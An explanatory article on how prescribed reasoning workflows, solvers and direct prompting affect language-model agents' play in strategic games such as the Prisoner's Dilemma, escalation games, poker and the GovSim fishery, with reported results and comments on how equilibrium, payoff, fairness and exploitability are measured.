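# Workflows versus direct prompting for language-model agents in strategic games

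## What is a workflow, and how is success in a game measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers increasingly use these models as agents, treating their output as actions, such as offers in a negotiation or moves in a game. The result of an action often depends on what someone else does at the same time. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such situations, and researchers use its small standard games to test language-model agents.

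In direct prompting, a developer gives a model a game's rules and the current situation and asks for its move or message, without prescribing any steps. A workflow, or scaffold, is a fixed series of prompted steps that the model goes through before it acts. Ordinary code sometimes runs the steps, but the model's weights (the numbers set in training) do not change. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, compared the two methods in ten textbook games and a bargaining task, using models that newer ones have since replaced.

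The meaning of "workflow" varies. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses it only for systems "orchestrated through predefined code paths", as opposed to agents, which direct their own steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for any code wrapped around a model. Hua and colleagues use "workflow" more loosely, for structured guidance of the model's reasoning. This wider sense is the useful one for games.

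### One game, four ways of asking

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or defect by giving the other away. Hua and colleagues turned the story into points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A payoff measures how much an outcome is worth to a player, and higher is better. Suppose a language model plays A.

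With direct prompting, the developer pastes in the table, explains that both players move at once and that the model should collect as many points as it can, and asks for a one-word answer. This leaves the model very little room to calculate. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that a model generally cannot follow a long chain of reasoning in the computation that produces one token (a word or part of a word).

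The second way adds a request to reason first, such as "Let's think step by step". The model then writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Van Duijn and colleagues recount early evidence from school arithmetic, where putting worked examples of the steps into the prompt raised accuracy on one benchmark from 16% to 47%. Later work found that adding only "Let's think step by step" also helped. But the developer does not specify which steps to take, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the model may compare the numbers in the table, or it may write a paragraph about trust and then cooperate.

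In the third way the developer writes the steps down. Hua and colleagues' procedure for games with simultaneous moves can serve as the list:

1. For each of A's moves, find B's best reply and what A would then earn. If A cooperates, B does better to defect (5 against 3) and A gets 0. If A defects, B again does better to defect (1 against 0) and A gets 1.
2. For each of B's moves, find A's best reply. If B cooperates, A should defect (5 against 3). If B defects, A should still defect (1 against 0).
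3. Combine these results into a strategy, looking for a pair of moves in which each is the best reply to the other. The only such pair is defect and defect.

A table with four cells hardly needs a list of steps, but one of the other games that Hua and colleagues used has thirty-six cells, which makes it easy to lose track. The list also sets an aim. A developer who replaced the first step with "find the outcome with the highest total" would push the same model, given the same table, towards cooperation.

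The fourth way runs each step as an independent call to the model, with its own context. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model as a function from a prompt to an answer that keeps nothing between calls. A step therefore receives another step's output only if the code passes it on. A first call might receive the table and return a forecast of B's move, and a second might receive the table and the forecast and return A's reply. Between them, code can check that the forecast names a legal move. The refined bargaining agent in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) worked similarly. It drafted several proposals, and a second call picked one of them. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) describes a chain of prompts for a Prisoner's Dilemma player, with a thinking stage before any exchange of messages.

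Splitting the work up shortens each prompt and lets the developer leave information out of it. Suppose A and B chat before they move, and B promises to cooperate. In one long prompt, the promise is still in the context when the model picks its move, whatever the list of steps says. With separate contexts, the developer can leave the chat out of the last call, so the promise can affect the move only through what the earlier calls passed on. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on this isolation in their work on surrogate goals, a technique for making threats less harmful, and they argue that a single long chain of thought cannot guarantee it. However, the extra calls take time and money, and a step may lack information it needs.

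Only the third and fourth ways are workflows, because simply asking a model to think prescribes no steps. In Hua and colleagues' ten games with known payoffs, the models without a workflow were already using chain-of-thought prompting rather than giving one-word replies, so those experiments compare free reasoning with prescribed reasoning.

A reasoning model differs from all four in its training, which teaches it to produce a long chain of thought by itself before it answers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a common method in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Habits such as revisiting a first approach emerge during training, without anyone writing them into a prompt.

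A reasoning model can develop something close to its own workflow. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a co-author (2026) had a small reasoning model play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They gave it the payoffs and the last ten rounds and asked for its next action. Most of its chains of thought reviewed the history, guessed the opponent's strategy and worked out the expected payoffs, but the order and length of these steps varied. Against opponents that always cooperated or always defected, the model spent about 31% of its reasoning on identifying the opponent's strategy. Against more ambiguous opponents, that share halved, and the model spent more of its reasoning on reciting past rounds and backtracking. A developer who wants the same steps every time still has to prescribe them, but can use a reasoning model inside that workflow.

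### Best responses, equilibria and fair shares

A best response is the move that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If U<sub>A</sub>(a, b) is A's payoff when A plays a and B plays b, then A's best response to b is the a that makes U<sub>A</sub>(a, b) largest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is A's best response to both of B's moves, which makes it a dominant move.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. That is, (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if U<sub>A</sub>(a\*, b\*) ≥ U<sub>A</sub>(a, b\*) for every move a available to A, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone rises from 3 to 5. Some games have several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 3 each if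 both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal. So are the two outcomes in which only one player defects, because any change from 5, 0 leaves the player who has 5 worse off. (Hua and colleagues write as though mutual cooperation were the only Pareto optimal outcome, which is less precise than their own definition.) Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would prefer 3, 3. The game is a dilemma because mutual defection is also its only equilibrium.

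Pareto optimality does not measure fairness, so researchers studying bargaining often also test whether a division is envy-free, meaning that each player values its own share at least as highly as the other's. For example, Alice and Bob might divide a book and a hat. Alice values the book at 7 and the hat at 3, while Bob values the book at 4 and the hat at 6. If Alice gets the book and Bob gets the hat, the division is envy-free, because each prefers their own item. If Alice gets both items, the division is still Pareto optimal, because Bob can gain only if Alice loses something. But it is not envy-free, because Bob has nothing and values Alice's share at 10.

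Each player judges by its own values, so the test doesn't require comparing Alice's points with Bob's. Some games have no division that passes. If Bob valued the book at 6 and the hat at 4, both players would prefer the book, and whoever went without it would envy the other.

### What a good score can mean

Suppose that someone announces that a workflow improved a model's play. The claim could be about how often play reached equilibrium, how much the model earned for itself, how much both sides earned together, how fair the result was, or how well the model stood up to an opponent out to take advantage of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these come apart almost at once:

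| A's move, B's move | A's payoff | Joint payoff | Gap between players | Nash equilibrium | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |

A's payoff is highest in the third row, and the joint payoff is highest in the first. The fourth row is the only equilibrium and has the lowest joint payoff. Hua and colleagues scored their ten games by how often play reached equilibrium, so two agents that cooperated and earned 3 points each counted as a failure, while two that defected and earned 1 each counted as a success. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can solve a game, but a poor measure of whether the players are better off. For their bargaining task, they separately recorded measures including the agreement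 rate, each side's score, the total score, and whether the division was envy-free and Pareto optimal.

Newer models can score well on the equilibrium measure while earning little. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. All but the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time, which is close to a perfect score on the equilibrium measure. But the models' average payoff was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate.

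An agent can also raise its own payoff while lowering the joint payoff within a single match. In an illustrative thirty-round game from Das, Dube and their co-author, the reasoning model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining twenty-three against an opponent that always cooperated. Under the payoffs in the table above, the model would score 136 points and its opponent 21, for a total of 157. If both had cooperated throughout, each would score 90, for a total of 180. Defecting would therefore give the model 46 more points but the pair 23 fewer, so whether it played well depends on whom it is supposed to serve.

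The last measure, exploitability, is how much an opponent can gain by changing its strategy while the agent's strategy stays fixed. Thirty rounds of mutual cooperation earn each side 90 points. If the agent always cooperates, an opponent that switches to constant defection earns 150, a gain of 60. If the agent instead plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The best an opponent can do then, even if it knows when the game will end, is cooperate until the final round and defect there, which earns 92 points, a gain of 2. Both agents cooperate fully with a cooperative partner, so a high joint payoff among cooperative players is little evidence of how exploitable an agent is.

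### Who is on the other side

All of these scores except the bare equilibrium test depend on the opponent. Tewolde and colleagues argue that in games like these, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population of other agents. In one of their games, Qwen3-30B ranked second of six when every model was equally common. When they simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, Qwen3-30B ended up second from last.

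Interpreting a workflow's results first requires knowing which players used one. In matched play, either both sides use a workflow or both use direct prompting. In mixed play, one side uses a workflow and the other uses direct prompting. A workflow can do very well in matched play and badly in mixed play, for instance if it makes generous offers that only a similar opponent returns.

"Badly" is itself ambiguous. An agent suffers a relative loss when it earns less than its opponent earns in the same game. It suffers an absolute loss when it earns less than it would have earned with another method against the same opponent. Some invented bargaining scores show the difference:

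| Agent's method | Opponent's method | Agent earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Direct prompting | 5 | 7 |
| Direct prompting | Direct prompting | 4 | 4 |
| Workflow | Workflow | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the agent with the workflow trails its opponent by 2 points, which is a relative loss. But it would have earned only 4 points against the same opponent without the workflow, so it gained 1 point and has no absolute loss. An owner who keeps the agent's winnings should be content with the workflow, while one who entered the agent in a tournament where only rank counts has reason to complain. If the second row were 6 points each, the agent would also have an absolute loss of 1, even though the game it actually played would be unchanged. Absolute loss therefore can't be determined from the first row alone.

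Only the opponent's method, which the agent does not control, changes between the first and third rows. The agent uses the workflow in both, so comparing them does not show that the workflow lowered the agent's score by a point. It shows that the opponent raised its own score from 6 to 7 by dropping the workflow. That extra point is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since direct prompting is only one method an opponent might try, and a method designed to exploit this particular workflow could gain more.

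## Do workflows help when the payoffs are known?

In a game with known payoffs, each player can see what every outcome is worth to everyone, but still has to work out what the other side will do. Hua and colleagues wrote two workflows for such games. Older models reached equilibrium more often with these workflows, especially in games where the players take turns. The workflows helped less in games with several equilibria, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they could lower both players' payoffs.

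### Working backwards from the last move

When both players move at once, the workflow is the list of best responses worked through earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they take turns, it is backward induction, which means solving the last decision first, using that answer to solve the decision before it, and so on back to the start.

Take the Escalation Game, which stands for two countries in a conflict. Alice moves first. If she backs down, the game ends and both players get 0. If she escalates, Bob can back down, which leaves Alice with 1 and Bob with −2, or he can escalate too. In that case Alice moves once more. Backing down now gives her −2 and Bob 1, while escalating again gives each of them −1. Backward induction solves the game in three steps:

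1. At her last choice, Alice gets −2 from backing down and −1 from escalating, so she would escalate. Both players would end on −1.
2. Bob can foresee this. Backing down gives him −2 and escalating leads to −1, so he would escalate.
3. Alice can foresee both of those moves. Escalating at the start would therefore bring her −1, while backing down gives her 0. She backs down, and the game ends at 0, 0.

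V<sub>i</sub>(h) is what player i will earn from point h onwards if everyone reasons this way. At an ending, V<sub>i</sub> is i's payoff. If player j moves at h, j picks the action a that makes V<sub>j</sub>(h·a) largest, where h·a is the point that a leads to. Every player's value at h then equals their value at h·a.

The procedure stops a player from counting on outcomes that the opponent would never allow. In TriGame, which has the largest tree of the ten games, one ending gives Alice 20 and Bob 3. But Bob can get 4 by avoiding it, so Alice should aim for an ending that gives her 4 and Bob 10.

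The model carries out these steps in words. The strategy it arrives at then stays in the prompt for every later message and move.

### Results in ten games

Hua and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, on five games with simultaneous moves and five with turns. Both sides used the same model and the same method, so this was matched play. For each model, game and method they ran ten trials without communication and ten more with four rounds of messages. The table gives the share of trials that ended in equilibrium:

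| Model | Direct, no talk | Workflow, no talk | Direct, talk | Workflow, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

(A few of these published averages don't match the results for the individual games. Without talk, those results give 0.48 for Sonnet with direct prompting and 0.75 for GPT-4o with the workflow.)

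Most of the improvement came in the turn-based games. When players could not talk, GPT-4o reached equilibrium in 14% of those games with direct prompting and in 82% with backward induction. Sonnet rose from 44% to 82% and Opus from 54% to 80%. In the simultaneous games, Sonnet rose from 52% to 70% and GPT-4o from 52% to 68%, but Opus fell from 64% to 62%. The workflow did little for o1, which had already reached equilibrium in 98% of the turn-based games.

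Some of the gain may come from writing more text rather than from the prescribed steps, even though the directly prompted models were already reasoning in a chain of thought. In the Draco Game, which also has turns, directly prompted GPT-4o never reached equilibrium when the players couldn't exchange messages, but reached it in eight of ten trials when they could, still without a workflow. Hua and colleagues suggest that the messages gave the models more room to deliberate. Their comparison of workflows with direct prompting would have been fairer if both methods had been given the same amount of text to write.

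They also warn that the choice of payoff numbers can strongly affect a model's performance. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt appear in many textbooks, so a model may recall the answer without working it out. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing a new payoff table for each training step.

### Where the prescribed steps failed

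In the Escalation Game, the three models other than o1 did badly even with backward induction. When the players did not communicate, these models reached equilibrium in 50%, 20% and 30% of trials. One strategy Opus wrote was to escalate every time because "a potential 1 or -1 reward is better than a guaranteed 0". Hua and colleagues attribute the poor results to numerical errors and a reluctance to settle for 0. Yet Opus had correctly worked out that Alice would prefer −1 to −2 at her last choice. Its mistake was to treat Bob's choice as a matter of luck, even though Bob would escalate given his payoffs.

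When the agents could talk, the workflow did worse than direct prompting in this game. Sonnet fell from 60% to 30%, GPT-4o from 40% to 20% and Opus from 60% to 40%. The samples are small, but all three models changed in the same direction. Perhaps a wrong strategy that stays in the prompt throughout a conversation is harder to overcome than having no strategy.

The workflow for simultaneous games has a different weakness. It starts by asking, for each of a player's own moves, how the opponent would best reply. But in a simultaneous game the opponent can't see the move and reply to it. A player who stops at this question will choose as though moving first, with the opponent watching. Working through the payoff tables by hand shows where that leads:

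| Game | Move that looks best | Payoffs if both choose it | Equilibrium rate, direct | Equilibrium rate, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Stag | 3, 3 | 0.0–0.4 | 1.0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Own favourite | 0, 0 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Wait-Go | Go | −4, −4 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Duopoly | Action 4 | −3, −3 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.3–1.0 |

The rates are ranges across the four models when the players could not talk. For the Stag Hunt, they count only the better equilibrium, in which both players hunt stag. In this game, mistakenly assuming that the other player will make the same choice does no harm, because it still leads both players to hunt stag, as every model did in every trial.

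In the Battle of the Sexes, Alice prefers the opera and Bob prefers football, but both would rather be together than apart. Each reasons their way to their own preferred event, so they end up apart. In the Wait-Go Game, two drivers meet at a junction and each concludes that the other will wait, so both go. With the workflow, Opus's score in that game fell from 70% to 10%. The workflow's later steps should reveal that each game has two equilibria, but they give no way to choose between them.

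Without communication, even perfect players would often fail to coordinate in the Wait-Go Game. In the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each goes with probability 1/3, so exactly one goes in only four games out of nine. A score of around 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. The players need a way to agree on who gives way, and messages provided one. With messages, directly prompted models reached equilibrium in 70% to 90% of Battle of the Sexes trials, and models using the workflow did so in 70% to 100%.

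The workflow's results were most uneven in the duopoly game, in which two firms choose how much to produce from six levels. Sonnet rose from 30% to 100%, GPT-4o from 20% to 50% and Opus from 10% to 60%, but o1 fell from 70% to 30%. Hua and colleagues could not see o1's reasoning, so they could not explain the drop. The model may have given too much weight to the opening question, which favours action 4, when the equilibrium is for both firms to choose action 3. The drop could also be due to chance. If the workflow made no difference to o1, ten trials of each method would still produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. In the trials with talk, o1 also fell, from 50% to 30%, which is some evidence of a real effect but does not rule out chance.

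### Is it rational to reach equilibrium?

Hua and colleagues call an agent rational if it maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, and they use their equilibrium score to measure this. The measure causes few problems in eight of their ten games, because no other outcome would make both players better off than the target equilibrium. The exceptions are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the duopoly game, where each firm would earn 7 instead of 6 if both held production down.

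After four rounds of talk, Sonnet, GPT-4o and Opus reached the Prisoner's Dilemma equilibrium, in which both agents defect, in only one of 30 trials with direct prompting. In most trials, they agreed to cooperate and then did. With the workflow, they defected on each other in 28 of 30 trials. This is one of the workflow's greatest successes by the equilibrium score, although both agents earned less than they would have by cooperating. By the same score, o1 did well without any workflow, defecting in nine of ten trials.

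There is still a good argument for defecting, because the promises were not binding and defection is the dominant move. Hua and colleagues see the cooperating models as too trusting, and an opponent that lied would have left them with nothing. In this sense the workflow made each agent's own move more rational. But a developer who controls both agents, or who can count on meeting agents like its own, is choosing between a method that earns each agent 3 points and one that earns each agent 1. I would call the workflow's effect here "closer to equilibrium" and use "rational" only when someone has said whose payoff is at stake.

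### Letting a solver do the calculation

A model that loses track of Bob's choice in the Escalation Game can leave the calculation to a solver, a program that computes strategies, by translating the game into a formal description. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) built such a workflow in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*. The model reads a plain-English description of a game and writes code that builds the game tree in Gambit, a standard game-theory program that can then find the equilibria. If the code crashes, the workflow sends the error message back to the model, which gets up to three attempts to fix the code.

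Hidden information is the hardest part of a game to translate into a tree. A tree for rock-paper-scissors might show Alice choosing before Bob, but it must also mark Bob's three decision points as indistinguishable to him. Otherwise, the solver will solve a different game, in which Bob sees Alice's move and always wins. Deng and colleagues therefore added a separate stage in which the model identifies hidden information before building the tree. Given five attempts at each of eleven games with hidden information, GPT-4o produced at least one correct tree for only two games without this stage and for all eleven with it.

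*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) tested a workflow for larger games in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a game's rules as a Python program. The model corrected errors in the program using tests drawn from five recorded plays of the game. A search algorithm then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations of how the game might continue. This search looks much further ahead than a model usually does when reasoning in words, though it does not compute an exact equilibrium. The resulting agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, four of them invented for the study.

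Code also prevents illegal moves, which can matter more than strategy. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. When the same model wrote code to check its moves, it made no illegal moves in 145 games and outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A solver can also handle games where listing best responses finds no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no pair of moves has each as the best reply to the other. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. Poker needs mixed strategies too, because a player who bets only with good cards reveals a good hand by betting. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, turned a poker solver's output into short written rules and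 gave these to language models in eight configurations. The average distance between the models' probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, where 0 is a perfect match. The models identified the solver's most frequent action 76% of the time, up from 57%.

*PokerSkill* (2026) puts detailed expert rules in the prompt and achieves competitive play in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em without a solver or extra training. The rules alone are not a strong strategy, so the model still has to judge how they apply to each situation.

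### Errors that remain

Solvers are most useful when a model understands the situation but acts on it badly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that this is common. They trained simple statistical models to recover what three open-weight language models encoded internally about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. Acting optimally on that information would have raised the language models' payoffs in about 95% of games. A solver could capture much of that gain, but it would have to work from the models' written estimates, which were less accurate than the recovered ones in four of five comparisons.

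The translation can also be wrong without causing a crash. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o correctly translated all seven games without hidden information in all five attempts, but did so for only four of the eleven games with hidden information. It translated Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, correctly in two of five attempts. The researchers checked the game trees by hand, which an agent cannot do in the middle of a game. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, Lehrach and colleagues' program still failed more than a fifth of its tests after they had used their full budget of 500 model calls. The program beat Gemini 2.5 Pro anyway, because Gemini played gin rummy so poorly.

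Automatic checks can catch some of these mistakes. *GENSTRAT* (2026) describes a check in which a model from a different family rebuilds a game from its rulebook alone, which exposes any disagreement between the two versions. The check flagged 66 of 68 harmful errors and no harmless changes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the legal moves in a model-written game with those in a version written by people. This test is stricter, but it only works for games that someone has already programmed.

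A model can misuse a solver even when the solver is correct. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use a poker solver. This goes beyond a workflow because the training changed the model's weights. In Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, the original model lost 68.5 chips over 100 games against a program that plays close to equilibrium, while the trained model lost 3. The remaining errors occurred because the model sometimes described the cards or bets incorrectly to the solver and sometimes ignored its correct advice. A workflow can prevent the second error by having code play the solver's move directly.

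Someone still has to decide what to ask the solver for. If asked for an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it will return mutual defection, however well it calculates. In negotiation, *ASTRA* (2025) uses a solver to optimise individual offers, so someone must also decide what counts as a good offer.

Equilibrium play can also be too cautious against opponents who make mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested agents against six styles of opponent in each of three games, most of them with exploitable habits such as bluffing too much. Their full workflow gives the model an equilibrium strategy as a starting point, along with estimates of the opponent's habits and lessons from earlier games. These are the average payoffs per game:

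| Agent | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Solver alone | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| Model given the equilibrium | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| Full workflow | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

In Goofspiel, a bidding game, the solver alone earned less than the model alone, and the full workflow earned more than twice as much as the solver. But a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can be exploited in turn. When Chen and colleagues had the full workflow play Leduc Hold'em against the model that was simply given the equilibrium strategy, it won only 8% of the games and lost an average of almost 3 chips per game.

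## Do prescribed reasoning steps make models more cooperative or more selfish?

Prescribed reasoning steps can make models more cooperative or more selfish, depending on the model and on what the steps make it work out. Most of the evidence comes from social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by doing something that hurts everyone if they all do it. The best-response steps that Hua and colleagues prescribed led models to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Other researchers have got a model to take turns by adding a prediction step, and have kept simulated lakes from being fished out by adding a sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes.

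### Predicting the other player's move

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 on ten-round games. In their version of the Battle of the Sexes, if both players choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, neither gets any. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers wrote a simple program that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its favourite in every round, so it matched the program only half the time and earned 50 points, whereas alternating in step with the program would have earned it 85.

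When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, but it did not use this ability when choosing its own move. They then required it to make the prediction before each choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this step, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 onwards.

The researchers also recruited 195 people to play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the step led to more coordination and higher scores for the human players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no detectable difference to the human players' scores.

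A correct prediction can also encourage defection. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. In their game, a player scores 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 8 for mutual cooperation, so this was the highest-scoring reply. Knowing the other player's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma can help one player at the other's expense, whereas in the Battle of the Sexes it helps both.

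The directly prompted GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so the comparison shows only that predicting first is better than not reasoning. It does not show that predicting first is better than other reasoning of the same length.

### What if everyone did that?

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a natural resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see each other's catches and talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A full run lasts 12 months.

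If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, next month's stock is 2(h − x), up to the lake's limit. The stock does not shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so x can be at most h/2. When the lake is full, the agents can safely take 50 tons, or 10 each. If they take 20 each, they empty it in the first month.

Many of the models did roughly that. GPT-4o did best, but its agents lasted the full year in only 53% of runs across the fishing version and two equivalent scenarios. Piatti and colleagues then tried universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable amount and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more, so the agents did not have to carry out the test themselves. The resource then lasted four months longer on average.

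Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing experiment with a few runs per setting, again using groups of copies. These are some of their results:

| Model | Months survived, without sentence | Months survived, with sentence | Tons per agent, without | Tons per agent, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
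| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 120.0 |

Several models that had failed without the sentence succeeded with it, but the weakest still failed and the strongest had little room to improve. GPT-4o's agents never overfished without the sentence, but they caught much less than they safely could have. Adding it increased their catch by 63%. The sentence seems to have helped them see how much they could take, since a call for restraint should not have increased their catch.

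All of these agents played with copies that had received the same universalisation sentence. Piatti and colleagues tested a selfish newcomer, but only among agents without the sentence. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. It is not known whether agents given the sentence would handle such a newcomer better.

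Curvo and colleagues also tested groups of mixed models, again without the sentence. GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after its partners suggested a limit. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, every run lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted that long. Among four GPT-4-turbo agents, a single GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to make the fish stock collapse within about four months.

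### Steps that lowered contributions

In a public goods game, players can contribute to a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a one-shot version with four players. Each starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all, and the contributions are doubled. Each contribution gives all four players 50 points, so the contributor loses 50 overall, whatever the others do. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

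When Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to choose directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Cooperation fell by about 60% when they had it write out five or six reasoning steps first, and with fifteen steps it contributed in only 33% of trials. In another test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again cut cooperation by 58%. GPT-4o had no live opponents in these tests and made a single choice without knowing whether the other players were cooperative or selfish.

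This method falls between free reasoning and a workflow, because Li and Shirado fixed the number of steps but let GPT-4o write them. In one example, the first steps were to clarify the objective, examine the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, and compare them. The plan ended with considering uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions had not told GPT-4o to be selfish.

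The payoffs also help explain why these results differ from GovSim's. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a selfish agent has a reason to preserve the lake if it cares about its long-term catch. In the one-shot public goods game, a selfish player always earns more by keeping its points. An agent that reasons accurately about its own earnings can therefore show restraint in GovSim but free-ride in the public goods game.

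### Is it the steps or the model?

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. This is a different experiment from adding steps to GPT-4o's prompt, because reasoning models have usually had different training. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated:

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning |
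|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every pair. But cooperation barely fell in the Claude row, which compares a single model with its thinking mode off and on. So I suspect that much of the drop in the OpenAI and Google pairs came from differences in training, although one model is not enough to confirm this.

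*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also compared ordinary models with reasoning models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 before being shared. In each round, the agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2.

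In the same study, o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning setting increased from low to medium to high. This is some evidence that more reasoning doesn't always reduce giving, but the high setting had only one run, and its agents contributed little or nothing in 30% of their decisions.

Models do not always cooperate without explicit reasoning either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models without it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, varying how much of the game's history they saw. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of one, but 25% with a length of eighty.

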